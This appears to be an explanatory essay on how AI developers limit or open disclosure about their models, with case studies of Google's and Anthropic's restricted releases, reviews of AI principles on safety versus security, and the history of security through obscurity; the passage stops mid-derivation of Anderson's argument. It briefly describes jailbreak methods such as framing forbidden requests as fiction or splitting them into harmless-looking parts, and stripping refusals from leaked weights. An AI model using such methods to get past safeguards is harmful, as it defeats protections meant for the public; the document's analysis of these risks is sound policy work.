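# Limiting disclosure about AI systems to prevent misuse, and transparency as a means of security

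## What can be disclosed about an AI system, to whom and when

Disclosure about an AI system means sharing information about the system, its flaws or the research behind it with someone outside the organisation that developed it. Developers often limit disclosure by withholding some of the information, delaying its release or giving it only to chosen recipients. One common reason is to prevent misuse, the deliberate use of an AI system, or of knowledge about it, to cause harm. The argument is that would-be attackers can do less if they know less. Many security engineers instead expect a system to become safer when outsiders can examine it, because outsiders find faults that the makers missed.

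The two sides disagree less than they appear to. For example, a developer could keep a dangerous model's files off the internet, as one side wants, and publish its test results, as the other wants. Finding where the two positions do conflict requires considering each item that could be disclosed separately, and this requires some vocabulary.

### Models, weights and safeguards

A model is a program that turns an input, such as a question or a folder of files, into an output, such as an answer, an image or a series of actions on a computer. Programmers write only a small part of what determines its behaviour. The rest is in the weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the outputs are good enough. Anyone with the weights and the necessary hardware can run the model privately and train it further to change its behaviour.

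Companies with the most capable models mostly keep the weights on their own servers and sell remote access. Customers send requests through a chat window or, from their own software, through an application programming interface (API), and receive only the model's output. The developer can monitor this traffic, refuse a request or close an account. According to *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its most capable model on general sale, customers pay $8 per million tokens of input (a token is a word or a piece of one) and $40 per million of output, and Anthropic retains their data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring.

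Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. Some are trained into the weights. OpenAI, for example, says it defends against cyber abuse partly by training its models to refuse clearly abusive requests while still helping with defence and education. Other safeguards sit around the model, such as filters on incoming requests and monitoring across the whole service. Someone who obtains the weights can run the model without the filters and can try to train the refusals away.

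A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safeguards, for instance by presenting a forbidden request as fiction or splitting it into parts that each look harmless. Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find such weaknesses before someone hostile does. Whether disclosing a jailbreak helps or harms depends largely on who receives it, because a red team's private report can help the owner fix the weakness, while a post on a public forum can give attackers a method they can use immediately.

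### What there is to disclose

The items below are ordered roughly from least to most directly usable. They are possibilities, and some are probably rare in practice.

| Item | What an attacker could do with it | What a defender could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| That the model exists | Learn that something is achievable, and start looking for a way in | Prepare before the model, or a rival's equivalent, is in wide use |
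| Its capabilities | Pick the best model for the job | Work out which attacks have become cheap, and fix those weaknesses first |
| Test results | See which steps the model does well and which still need a human expert | Check the developer's claims and contest a decision to release |
| Training data and design | Build a similar model, or plant harmful text where the developer collects data | Look for gaps and planted text, and build sounder products on the model |
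| How the safeguards work | Write requests that the filters will miss | Find the holes and report them, or copy a good design |
| Known flaws | Exploit them until someone fixes them | Fix them, work around them or warn users |
| Code | Search it for bugs, or reuse it in another system | Search it for the same bugs and repair them |
| Weights | Run the model unwatched, strip its refusals and practise jailbreaks without limit | Study the model's inner workings and test it without the developer's permission |

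Developers usually publish several of these items together. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* is an index of short documents, one per model or family of models, that outline how the company designed and evaluated each. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), a model card should cover known limitations, approaches to mitigation and safety performance, which are three rows of the table. Google DeepMind summarises its evaluations in the cards and publishes the full results in longer safety reports. Anthropic's equivalent of the long report is the system card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) includes more about training data than earlier cards did, and the company said it hoped this would help other developers build more robust and responsible applications. That argument belongs in the table's right-hand column. It doesn't settle how useful the same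 paragraph is to an attacker, though at a model card's level of detail it is probably not very useful.

A table like this one can obscure differences in level of detail. The statement "We filter questions about biology" and a complete copy of the filter both belong under "how the safeguards work", but the copy is far more useful to someone trying to get past the filter. The rows also differ in how long the information stays dangerous. A description of a flaw loses most of its value to attackers once everyone has installed the fix, and a developer can replace a filter whose workings have leaked, but nobody can recall a model's weights once strangers have copied them.

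### Audience and timing

A developer can disclose information to the public, which certainly includes attackers, or to a narrower audience that may not include them. A regulator or other government body may be able to demand changes but may lack the staff to judge what it receives. Vetted researchers can test the developer's claims themselves, usually under an agreement that limits what they may publish. Sharing with other developers is awkward because they are competitors, but a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's, and only the other company can fix its own model.

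A developer can publish a redacted version of a document and reserve the full text for itself and any readers it chooses. For example, the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, models that Anthropic released earlier in 2026, links to a "Redacted Risk Report" dated August 2026.

Developers can also choose whether to disclose something immediately, after a delay, or never. They tend to publish capability scores immediately because the scores help sell the product. Delaying disclosure of a known flaw gives the developer time to fix it. Delaying a model's wider release can also give defenders a head start. This is the stated purpose of Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, which gives governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies early access to advanced models so that they can find and patch holes in their own systems. Most leading companies choose never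 to release the weights of their best models.

### Withholding information and withholding access

Information about a model and access to it are different things, and a developer can restrict either one alone. Withholding information leaves people ignorant of facts about the system. Withholding access leaves them unable to use it, however much they have read. (Letting chosen people use or study a model under conditions, without handing over the weights, goes by the name of structured access.)

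Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025 without a model card, although it had promised at an international summit in Seoul the year before to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations publicly and to be transparent about its risk assessments (Fortune, 2025). A spokesperson told Fortune on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that the documentation was "forthcoming", but the card had still not appeared a week later. It is hard to see how the delay could have hindered misuse, since an attacker with an account could find out what the model would do by prompting it. The delay did withhold information from people who wanted to check Google's testing.

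Restrictions on information and restrictions on access affect each other. Each answer from a model reveals a little about it, and with enough answers a competitor can train another model to imitate it, a technique called distillation. Giving someone the weights also gives them access to the model, so the distinction does not apply to that row of the table.

A developer can also withdraw access to a system, but it cannot take back information, such as a system card, that people have already downloaded. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, and the model was then unavailable for a period. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the product page for the model's successor, the company restored access for a set of US organisations once the US government had approved.

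### Gemini 4 Argon

Two releases from autumn 2026 show developers withholding access while publishing a good deal, though they published different things.

On 30 September Google unveiled Gemini 4 Argon, its most capable model at the time. It withheld the model from the general public for the time being (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reported that only a group of trusted cybersecurity defenders could use it, and that Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary pre-release process. So at least two groups besides Google's own staff, the defenders and the US government, had some view of the model that the public did not.

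Google gave the public a table of benchmark scores the same day and claimed that Argon beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on several tests. *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) also lists the future prices ($2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens) and the order in which users will get access, starting with subscribers to Google's most expensive plan. Google gave no date beyond "soon". It mentioned work on making the model harder to misuse and distil.

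General release followed on 13 October, when Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Two hours later came a separate post on safety, Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The long document, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), bears the date October 2026, so it too came after the restricted launch. It covers much that the September announcement had left out: threat models for chemical, biological and cyber misuse, testing by outside parties, and how Google rates the severity of jailbreaks. (Google DeepMind's index lists Argon's model card as "Updated 13 October 2026", which leaves open whether an earlier version was up during the restricted fortnight.)

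In the table's terms, Google disclosed the model's existence and capabilities immediately, and the fuller account of tests and safeguards up to two weeks later. One argument for that order is that few people could use the model in the meantime, and all of them were supposed to be defenders. But if the long report came out with the general release, as the date of the safety post suggests, outsiders could not dispute its findings before Google opened the model to everyone.

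Google could also set rules for the early users, which it could not do for readers of a report. Its safety report lists the Fairwind Program under trusted access. Google DeepMind runs background checks on organisations that apply, and partners may use the models only for defensive work and academic research. They must limit access to their internal security teams and track which employees use the models and for what. They may not share or resell access. These controls do not depend on keeping the public from learning about the model.

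### Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to a handful of organisations, having judged that no existing safeguards were good enough for a wider release, and put a model of the same class on general sale less than three months later. The main change was in the safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced one underlying model under two names. In Fable 5, the public version, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered queries on some sensitive topics. Anthropic set this mechanism cautiously and expected it to catch some harmless requests, though on average it was triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had some of those safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

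The current pair of models, announced on 9 November in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), works the same way. Anyone can use Fable 5.2. In most Claude applications, flagged cybersecurity queries still go to Opus 4.8, and flagged biology queries go to the newer Opus 5. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos 5.2 at the same price.

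Anthropic made no secret of what the restricted version can do, including in the very fields that are the reason for the restriction. These are some of the scores on its public product pages:

| Test | Mythos 5.2 | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench (cybersecurity) | 76.3% | 61.7% | 67.6% |
| CVE Rediscovery (cybersecurity) | 89.6% | 78.3% | 81.3% |
| De novo binder design (proteins) | 85.1% | 79.1% | 82.6% |

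Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the system card's account of an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Thirteen of 16 participants in the first scenario and 14 of 16 in the second thought the task would have been impossible within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic described persistent failures of judgement, such as overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work.

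An attacker can learn from the scores that Mythos is worth breaking into, but very little about how to do it. The list of weaknesses is slightly more useful to an attacker, since it indicates where a human expert would still have to step in. The same pages are also valuable to critics, and Mowshowitz used them to identify something Anthropic had left out. He agreed that the model had not crossed the company's next threshold for biological risk, but complained that readers could not tell what result would have crossed it.

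Disclosures about the safeguards are more delicate. Fable and Mythos are the same model, so anyone who gets a request past Fable's filters reaches the system that Mythos users had to apply for. In the system card for the June models, Anthropic published results from internal and external red teaming of the cyber safeguards, gave more detail on how they work, and concluded that breaking them was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". If that is right, a general description of the safeguards adds little risk. It also gives friendly researchers a starting point for testing them, and Anthropic would presumably want to hear from those researchers first if its conclusion is wrong.

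Neither company published the weights, and both held back some form of use while publicising capabilities. Whether developers should disclose less is therefore too broad a question to have one answer. It is more useful to ask what developers would need to withhold, from whom and for how long, to reduce misuse.

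## What AI principles mean by safety and security

Digital Journal attributed Google's decision to hold back Gemini 4 Argon to "safety concerns", and Google titled its long document on the model a "Safety & Security Report". The words "safety" and "security" also appear in the AI principles that companies, governments and professional bodies have published, mostly since 2016. Their meaning matters for disclosure because secrecy about a model's design might slow down a thief, but it does nothing to prevent an accident and may stop an outsider from foreseeing one.

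### How reviews of the principles define the words

Several groups of researchers have collected AI principles documents and recorded the themes in each. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld et al., 2020) covers 36 documents. It defines safety as the proper internal functioning of a system and security as resistance to external threats. Safety appeared in 22 of the documents (61%) and security in 24 (67%). Two related themes were much rarer, with 8% of the documents calling for security by design, which means building protection in from the start, and 11% calling for predictability.

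According to the passages on security, developers should test how well their systems resist attack, share information about vulnerabilities, and protect data. Because sharing vulnerabilities requires disclosure and protecting data limits it, a developer who promises "security" in this sense has not committed to either openness or secrecy.

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) coded 84 documents on AI principles and grouped "safety" and "security" under non-maleficence, a term from medical ethics for not doing harm, along with words such as "precaution" and "prevention". The category appeared in 60 of the documents. When drafters specified the harm, they mostly meant discrimination, loss of privacy or bodily injury, though some mentioned cyberwarfare and malicious hacking.

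Transparency was the most common principle, appearing in 73 of the 84 documents, so at least 49 must contain both transparency and non-maleficence. Most drafters apparently saw no tension between the two, since they usually argued that transparency would reduce harm and improve AI. Many wanted developers to disclose more, but they disagreed widely about what to disclose, and their suggestions included source code, limitations and investments. Jobin and colleagues concluded that it was unclear how to resolve conflicts between principles.

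In *Artificial intelligence ethics guidelines for developers and users*, Ryan and Stahl (2021) reviewed 91 guidelines, 82 of them from that earlier collection. They gave safety and security separate entries, but the contents overlap. The security entry opens with a sentence from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that ends in "safety risks", and the safety entry includes a demand for procedures to deal with security breaches. Ryan and Stahl chose to stay close to the documents and to keep near-synonyms apart where the drafters did, so the overlap probably comes from the guidelines rather than the coding.

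The largest of these reviews, *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, 2023), covers 200 documents from 37 countries. According to its summary, private companies defend reliability more than any other principle. Reliability could mean freedom from accidents, resistance to attack or both, so it is unclear which the companies cared about.

Counts like these measure how many drafters mentioned a theme but give little indication of how seriously they took it. The first three reviews also draw on documents written before ChatGPT's release, when few people outside research had tried to bypass a model's safeguards through prompting.

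### Jailbreaks

Jailbreaks are hard to classify if safety concerns a system's inner workings and security concerns outside threats. A jailbreak is an attack from outside, which makes it a security matter, but it gets the model to do something harmful that its developer trained it not to do, which looks like a safety failure.

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two by what needs protection. Safety protects the surroundings from the system, and security protects the system from hostile people. In a jailbreak, an attacker first breaks the system's safeguards, and the system may then harm its surroundings. Critics of jailbreak research used to point out that a jailbroken chatbot's instructions for making a bomb were too naive to be useful. Qi and colleagues replied that a broken safeguard is a security failure whatever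 the system then produces, and that studying such failures early would help with more powerful models later. This reply depended on models becoming more dangerous. The cybersecurity scores that Anthropic has published for Mythos 5.2 suggest that they have, at least in that field.

Accidental failures and deliberate attacks also require different ways of measuring risk. If nobody is trying to cause a failure, engineers can estimate how often each fault occurs and reduce the average loss over the inputs they expect. The average is a poor guide against an attacker, who chooses the input. A fault that ordinary users would trigger once in a million tries might occur every time for someone who knows how to trigger it. Security engineers therefore try to reduce the loss from the worst input an attacker could find, and a single successful attack can discredit a defence that does well on average.

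The difference between safety and security is a fairly good reason to treat some disclosures differently from others. Publishing the details of a one-in-a-million fault hardly changes how often honest users run into it, but it can show an attacker how to trigger it. When the United States considered sharing nuclear know-how with other countries, it often found safety techniques easier to share than security techniques, because information about security could expose weaknesses in its own systems. Officials had to choose their words carefully, because Chinese (*anquan*) and Russian (*bezopasnost*) each have a single word for both ideas. Disclosures about AI are harder to sort this way, because the same weakness in a model can both cause accidents and help attackers.

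Vague wording also has practical consequences. Qi and colleagues found that one of Meta's 2023 reports on its Llama models used "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in a discussion of AI security. The US Food and Drug Administration already had risk rules for medical devices, but in 2014 it had to issue separate guidance to get manufacturers to consider cybersecurity, and Congress legislated on the matter in 2022. Whether an incident is called a safety failure or a security failure can also affect who pays for the harm. Under US law, a company that built no safeguards might be liable, while one that followed best practice might not be if users broke through its safeguards. A developer could therefore have a financial reason to describe an incident as an attack.

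### Attempts to repair the definitions

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish safety from security by intent. They define safety as a system's property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes, and security as its resilience to intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. They give the example of a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, which the receiver recalculates to detect changes caused by noise. But an attacker can change the message and calculate a new checksum to match, so to detect deliberate changes the sender needs a code that nobody can calculate without a secret key.

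The illustration is good because noise has no intentions, whereas users have intentions that developers can't always discern. Qi and colleagues note that people sometimes feed a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for amusement, citing Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that failed in this way in 2016. If intent determines what counts as an attack, the same input is an attack from one person and perhaps an accident from another.

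Lin and colleagues were reacting against a much broader usage. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which the UK government supported, counts preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes" as part of safety. It defines security as resilience to technical interference, such as cyberattacks and leaks of a model's source code. On that definition, keeping the code from leaking is part of security, not just a means to it. A developer who chooses to publish its code has not suffered a leak, but people who use "security" in this way might come to treat secrecy as the normal state of a secure system.

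*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) proposes an even broader definition, under which every effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI should count as AI safety, including work on bias, misinformation and privacy. The paper uses conceptual engineering, a philosophical method that asks which concept would be best to have instead of describing the one in use. One advantage of its definition is that nobody can drop a harm from the agenda by calling it something else. The definition is less useful for decisions about disclosure, because publishing a flaw so that people can avoid it and hiding the flaw so that attackers can't use it would both count as safety.

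The narrower definitions agree about easy cases and come apart over misuse:

| Case | Inner workings or outside threat? | What needs protection? | Did anyone mean harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driverless car misreads the road in a downpour and hits someone | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| A thief copies a model's weights | Security | Security | Security |
| A jailbreak gets a chatbot to write malicious code | Both | A security failure that may lead to a safety failure | Security |
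| A chatbot writes malicious code for anyone who asks | Strictly, neither | Safety | Security |

In the last case the model is working as built and nobody has attacked it. Qi and colleagues would call this a safety problem, since they list the refusal of harmful requests among the aims of safety work. Lin and colleagues list the prevention of deliberate misuse under security, although their own definition requires an attack on the system. This disagreement is a problem because this kind of misuse is a large part of the case for limiting disclosure. A developer would be clearer if it named the misuse it fears instead of citing "safety" or "security".

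### The OECD principle and the UK institute

The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, avoids the problem by using "safety" and "security" together. OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* says AI systems should function appropriately throughout their lives, in normal use, "foreseeable use or misuse" and other adverse conditions. Robustness here means the ability to withstand adverse conditions, including digital attacks. The current text warns of unreasonable "safety and/or security risks", while the 2019 version, as Ryan and Stahl give it, mentions only safety risks.

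Because the principle covers foreseeable misuse, a developer bears some responsibility for a chatbot that writes malicious code for anyone who asks. To address such risks, the OECD's explanation of the principle recommends risk management at every stage and traceability, not secrecy. Traceability means keeping records about the data, such as where it came from and how the developer cleaned it, though not necessarily the data itself. Someone investigating a failure could learn a lot from these records without the developer publishing anything that an attacker could reuse.

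In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) reports that experts agree AI security means protecting models from outside threats such as hacking, data breaches and poisoned training data, but use "safety" more loosely. The article also raises the worry that a narrower approach might leave out ethical concerns such as bias.

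The experts' definition doesn't fit the institute very well, though. Much of its work is testing whether models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make weapons, and the aim there is to protect the public. "Security" in the new name seems closer to national security than to the security of a model. The difference affects who should receive information. A company protecting its model from thieves has reason to tell outsiders as little as possible about its defences, whereas a government protecting the public from a model needs the company to tell it a good deal.

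### The Montréal Declaration

Some AI principles themselves limit transparency. The Montréal Declaration (2018), one of the documents that Jobin and colleagues coded, came out of a Université de Montréal consultation with more than 500 citizens, experts and other participants. It has ten principles, and two clauses of the eighth, on prudence, appear to conflict.

Clause 8.2 describes it as prudent to "restrict open access and public dissemination to its algorithm" when misuse of an AI system "endangers public health or safety" and is highly likely to occur. Clause 8.5 also concerns dangerous systems, but it calls for disclosure by public institutions and businesses in sectors that pose a significant danger to people or to society. They are to share, publicly and "on a global scale", the errors and flaws they discover.

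Read literally, 8.2 and 8.5 don't contradict each other, because they cover different items. Suppose a company's system designs drug molecules, but someone could easily use it to design poisons. The company could keep the algorithm secret under 8.2 and still announce, under 8.5, that the system underestimates the side effects of a certain class of drugs. The announcement would help patients without helping anyone design poisons.

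The clauses do conflict in purpose when the flaw itself enables misuse. If the company discovers a jailbreak that makes the system design nerve agents, publishing it would keep the algorithm secret, as 8.2 recommends, but defeat the purpose of that secrecy. Clause 8.1, which calls for mechanisms to limit harmful uses, would weigh against publication. Some flaws may also be impossible to describe usefully without revealing how the algorithm works.

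The drafters foresaw difficulties of this sort and included rules for reading the text. The principles are not ranked, though circumstances may give one more weight than another. Readers must interpret them consistently, and as a general rule each principle stops applying where another begins. These rules govern how the ten principles relate to each other, but nothing suggests that clauses within a single principle should work differently.

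Other parts of the Montréal Declaration suggest a consistent reading. Clause 5.4 requires that errors and security breaches be reported to the relevant authorities, stakeholders and the people affected, and 8.5 sets no deadline for telling everyone else. The company could therefore report the jailbreak privately at once, fix it, and publish afterwards. This resolves the conflict for fixable flaws, but it remains for a dangerous flaw with no fix, where the only guidance is the general advice to weigh principles according to circumstances.

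Clause 5.10 is harder to reconcile with 8.2 because it says AI research should remain "open and accessible to all", with no exception for dangerous research. The drafters did include an exception in 5.5, which opens to everyone the code that public authorities use for decisions, except where misuse would carry a high risk of serious danger. Because the principles are not ranked, readers can argue either that prudence limits openness, which would support restricting publication, or the reverse.

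Even where 8.2 applies, it restricts only the general public's access. Under 5.3, the relevant public authorities and stakeholders must always have access to an algorithm's code, whether the algorithm is public or private, so that they can check it. A company that cited 8.2 to withhold its code from everyone would be misusing the clause.

In the French text, the Déclaration de Montréal (2018), the danger in clause 8.2 must be serious (*danger sérieux*). The English version omits this condition, so it sets a slightly lower bar for secrecy. The French also uses one word, *sécurité*, where the English has "safety" in 8.2 and "security" in 8.3, the clause on testing systems before sale. An argument based on the contrast between those two English words would therefore depend on the translation.

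The word "algorithm" is a bigger problem, because in 2018 it probably called to mind a procedure or a piece of code, while with current models the weights matter more. The glossary defines an algorithm, in the context of AI, as the series of operations applied to input data to achieve the desired result. In a trained model, the weights determine what those operations are, so the definition can be read to include them, and probably should be. Otherwise 8.2 would restrict the procedure or code but not the weights, which are more dangerous.

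### OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, when it still published most of its research. In it, the company forecast that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. The company didn't define either concern or say who would decide that one was serious enough to limit publishing. The sentence also doesn't commit OpenAI to withholding anything in particular, so it would be hard to show that the company had violated it.

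The split between kinds of research is sensible but incomplete. A method for making models more capable helps anyone who wants a capable model, including people who would misuse it, while a method for making models behave mostly helps people who want well-behaved models. But some safety research consists of finding ways past safeguards, and papers on this help attackers too. The Charter gives conflicting instructions for such a paper, to share it because it is about safety and to withhold it because of security.

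OpenAI has since issued another set of principles without a rule of this kind. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. OpenAI (2026) said in a policy agenda dated 3 June that these five guide its work. The only promise of transparency among them is that the company will be open about when, how and why the principles change.

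Altman also recalls that OpenAI was nervous about releasing the weights of GPT-2, a text-writing model from 2019. He calls this "a misplaced worry", but credits it with leading the company to iterative deployment, the practice of releasing successive models so that society can adjust to each. GPT-2's release did no great damage, which is some evidence that developers can overestimate a danger. But GPT-2 was weak by present standards, so its release is almost no evidence about the danger of releasing the weights of a model that can break into computer networks.

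### The ACM's statements

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for people in computing, wrote its 2017 principles mainly in response to biased decisions by algorithms, for instance about loans or jobs. The principles appear in full in ACM SIGAI's *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017). The exception to transparency is in the principle on training data. The ACM holds that public scrutiny of the data gives the best chance of correcting it, but that three concerns can justify restricting access to "qualified and authorized individuals": privacy, trade secrets, and the risk that revealing the analysis would help "malicious actors to game the system".

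Gaming a system means changing what it measures to get a better result, as when a fraudster learns which transactions trigger a bank's alarm and keeps just below the limit. This is a real problem, but the exception makes it seem broader than it is, since people can only game a measurement they can change. Trade secrets are a different sort of reason, because they protect the company's income rather than the public. When a company cites all three concerns at once, outsiders can't tell which one led it to withhold information.

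Five years later, the ACM kept the exception but limited it. *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems* (Baeza-Yates and Matthews, 2022) repeats the same three concerns almost word for word, but adds that they should not be used to justify "limiting third-party scrutiny" and that developers must still admit and fix their errors. It also drops the word "authorized", so access now depends on being qualified. However, it moves the exception from the principle on data to a general list of trade-offs, which arguably lets developers apply it to more than data.

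The 2022 statement also asks for more transparency for systems with more impact, such as those that put human life at risk. Clause 8.2 of the Montréal Declaration recommends less public access as the danger from misuse grows. A developer can satisfy both by keeping the algorithm from the public while letting qualified outsiders test the system. To support such testing, Baeza-Yates and Matthews suggest giving testers access, including through an API, and removing any terms of service that discourage them from publishing their findings.

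## Why security engineers distrust secrecy

The ACM's advice to let testers publish what they find fits a rule security engineers apply to their own work, which is to assume that an attacker will find out how the system works. The usual slogan is "no security through obscurity". Taken literally, the slogan is stricter than the rule, which matters to a developer who wants to hide some things and publish others.

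### From locks to ciphers

In 1851 the American locksmith Alfred Hobbs came to London for the Great Exhibition and picked two locks that the British public thought unpickable. *The spectacle of security* (Churchill, 2015) reports that Hobbs got wide credit for opening Chubb's "detector" lock within 30 minutes, although Chubb contested this. Hobbs took 51 hours to pick the other lock, which had sat for decades in the window of its maker, Bramah, with an offer of 200 guineas to anyone who could devise a tool to pick it.

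Some people worried that discussing the weaknesses of locks in public would help burglars. In *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853), Hobbs and Dodd replied that rogues "know already much more than we can teach them". They compared the worry to an earlier one about exposing how milkmen adulterated London's milk. The milkmen already knew the tricks, so the exposure informed only their customers. Hobbs and Dodd also expected open criticism to lead to better locks.

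Hobbs was hardly neutral, since he represented an American firm that competed with Chubb and Bramah. Ordinary burglars also probably did not already know how to do something that took him 51 hours. Churchill finds that public lock-picking contests improved lock designs and buyers' confidence less than many firms and observers had hoped. In 1854 Chubb's foreman publicly picked one of Hobbs's own locks. Hobbs answered that it was a cheap model and that he had already disclosed and corrected the flaw, but the correction would not have helped anyone who still had the old version. Many people also kept using an older type of lock because it was far cheaper, even though a burglar could map it with a piece of wax.

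Security engineers usually cite a version of the argument that comes from military codes. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a cipher that an army could use by telegraph. In the English translation given by *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, the system must "not demand secrecy", so that it can fall into enemy hands without inconvenience. The correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like.

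A very weak cipher shows the difference between a system and its key. Suppose two people replace each letter with a number, counting through the alphabet from a secret starting point. The system is the method of numbering, and the key is the starting point. This cipher fails Kerckhoffs's test because an enemy who knows the system has only 26 starting points to try. A modern cipher has too many possible keys for anyone to try them all, and its designers can publish everything else about it.

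In 1949 the American mathematician Claude Shannon built the same assumption into his theory of secrecy systems. Engineers now quote it as Shannon's maxim, "the enemy knows the system".

Kerckhoffs's principle forbids relying on a secret design, but it allows secrecy as an extra layer of protection. An army may keep its cipher machines under guard, provided that its messages would stay secret if the enemy captured one. The principle treats designs and keys differently mostly for practical reasons. Manufacturers, operators and former employees all know the design, and all users depend on the same one, so a leak can mean replacing every machine. If a key leaks, the correspondents only need to pick another.

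### The case for openness, and where AI differs

Security researchers have extended this principle from ciphers to computer systems in general, and some call the result security by transparency. Much of it is unwritten custom, but the argument for it has a few recognisable parts.

A claim of security means little without a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they know and can do, and what the system is supposed to protect. A chatbot that resists a curious teenager may not resist a professional who works on it for a month. If the developer states which kind of attacker it had in mind, outsiders can check whether the defences fit the claim. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the threat model should assume that the attacker knows the design.

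Security engineers also distrust secrecy because outsiders find flaws that the makers missed. *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* describes a recent case. HAWK is a proposed method for signing digital messages that is meant to withstand quantum computers, and it was fairly far along in an evaluation for a future standard when Anthropic, using AI, found an attack that roughly halves its bits of security. (Each bit doubles the work of breaking a scheme, so a drop from 128 bits to 64 would cut the work from about $2^{128}$ steps to about $2^{64}$.) Because the design was public, the weakness was found before anyone depended on HAWK. But the experts who had already examined it missed the attack, so a long public review is weaker evidence of security than it may seem.

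An obscure design can go without serious review for much longer. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, helped to find flaws in the processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs. He writes in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* that the processors had been around for some 20 years and that few people outside the payment industry had paid attention to them. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, many more soon followed, and the technology became largely ineffective. When Citibank obtained an injunction in 2003 to stop reports of flaws in cash machines, Anderson and his colleagues published their attacks just before the hearing, and people downloaded the technical report more than 110,000 times.

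Openness can also give the public a reason to trust a system. A buyer can't see whether a lock or a cipher is any good, and every seller praises its own product. The Victorian lockmakers held their contests partly to give buyers better evidence.

Most security engineers would agree that hiding a design can make an attack harder, since attackers then have to work out the design for themselves. *Gaming Security by Obscurity* points to an inconsistency in how cryptographers think about attackers. They assume that attackers have limited computing power but unlimited ingenuity, as if someone will eventually discover every workable attack. If ingenuity is limited too, a defender might gain some security by studying attackers' methods and adapting to them.

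The comparison with ciphers also has limits. Publishing a model's training data could permanently expose personal information, a risk that reviewers of a cipher never have to consider because a cipher has no training data. A cipher gets no weaker if its designer knows how reviewers will test it, but a developer who knows the questions in a test can train a model to answer them without making it any better at the underlying task.

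The largest difference is probably in how flaws are repaired. A programmer can often fix a bug by changing a few lines of code, but training a model to refuse one kind of request may make it refuse harmless ones or change its behaviour in unrelated areas. Software updates break things too, and Anderson notes that customers sometimes delay installing them for that reason, but programmers at least know which lines they changed. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argue that such differences make the norms of software security a poor guide for AI.

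### Anderson's argument that openness helps both sides equally

Openness can help both defenders and attackers find flaws. Anderson proved that under certain standard assumptions it helps both equally. His proof uses reliability growth theory, which engineers developed to predict how often software will fail after a given amount of testing.

Suppose a large program has many flaws, and testers try inputs at random. Flaw $i$ has a probability $E_i$ of showing up in any one test, so the probability that it remains undetected after $t$ tests is about $e^{-E_i t}$. If programmers fix every flaw as soon as a tester finds it, the failure rate on the next test is the sum, over all the flaws, of the chance that the flaw is still there multiplied by the chance that the test sets it off:

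$$E(t) = \sum_i E_i\, e^{-E_i t} \approx \frac{K}{t}$$

Here $K$ is a constant that depends on how good the code was initially. (Anderson's main text omits the factor $E_i$ from the sum, but his appendix includes it.) Roughly speaking, testers have already found nearly all the flaws that show up much more often than once in $t$ tests, and much rarer flaws hardly ever cause failures. Most failures therefore come from flaws that show up about once in $t$ tests, and doubling the testing only halves the failure rate.

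Now suppose the developer hides the source code, which makes each flaw $\lambda$ times harder to find. This has two effects:

1. The testers' $t$ tests accomplish only as much as $t/\lambda$ tests would have done with the code in view. More flaws survive, and someone who could see the code would run into them at a rate of $K/(t/\lambda)$, which is $\lambda K/t$.
2. The attackers can't see the code either, so each of their attempts is only $1/\lambda$ as likely to succeed.

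Multiplying the two gives the rate at which attackers succeed:

$$\frac{1}{\lambda} \times \frac{\lambda K}{t} = \frac{K}{t}$$

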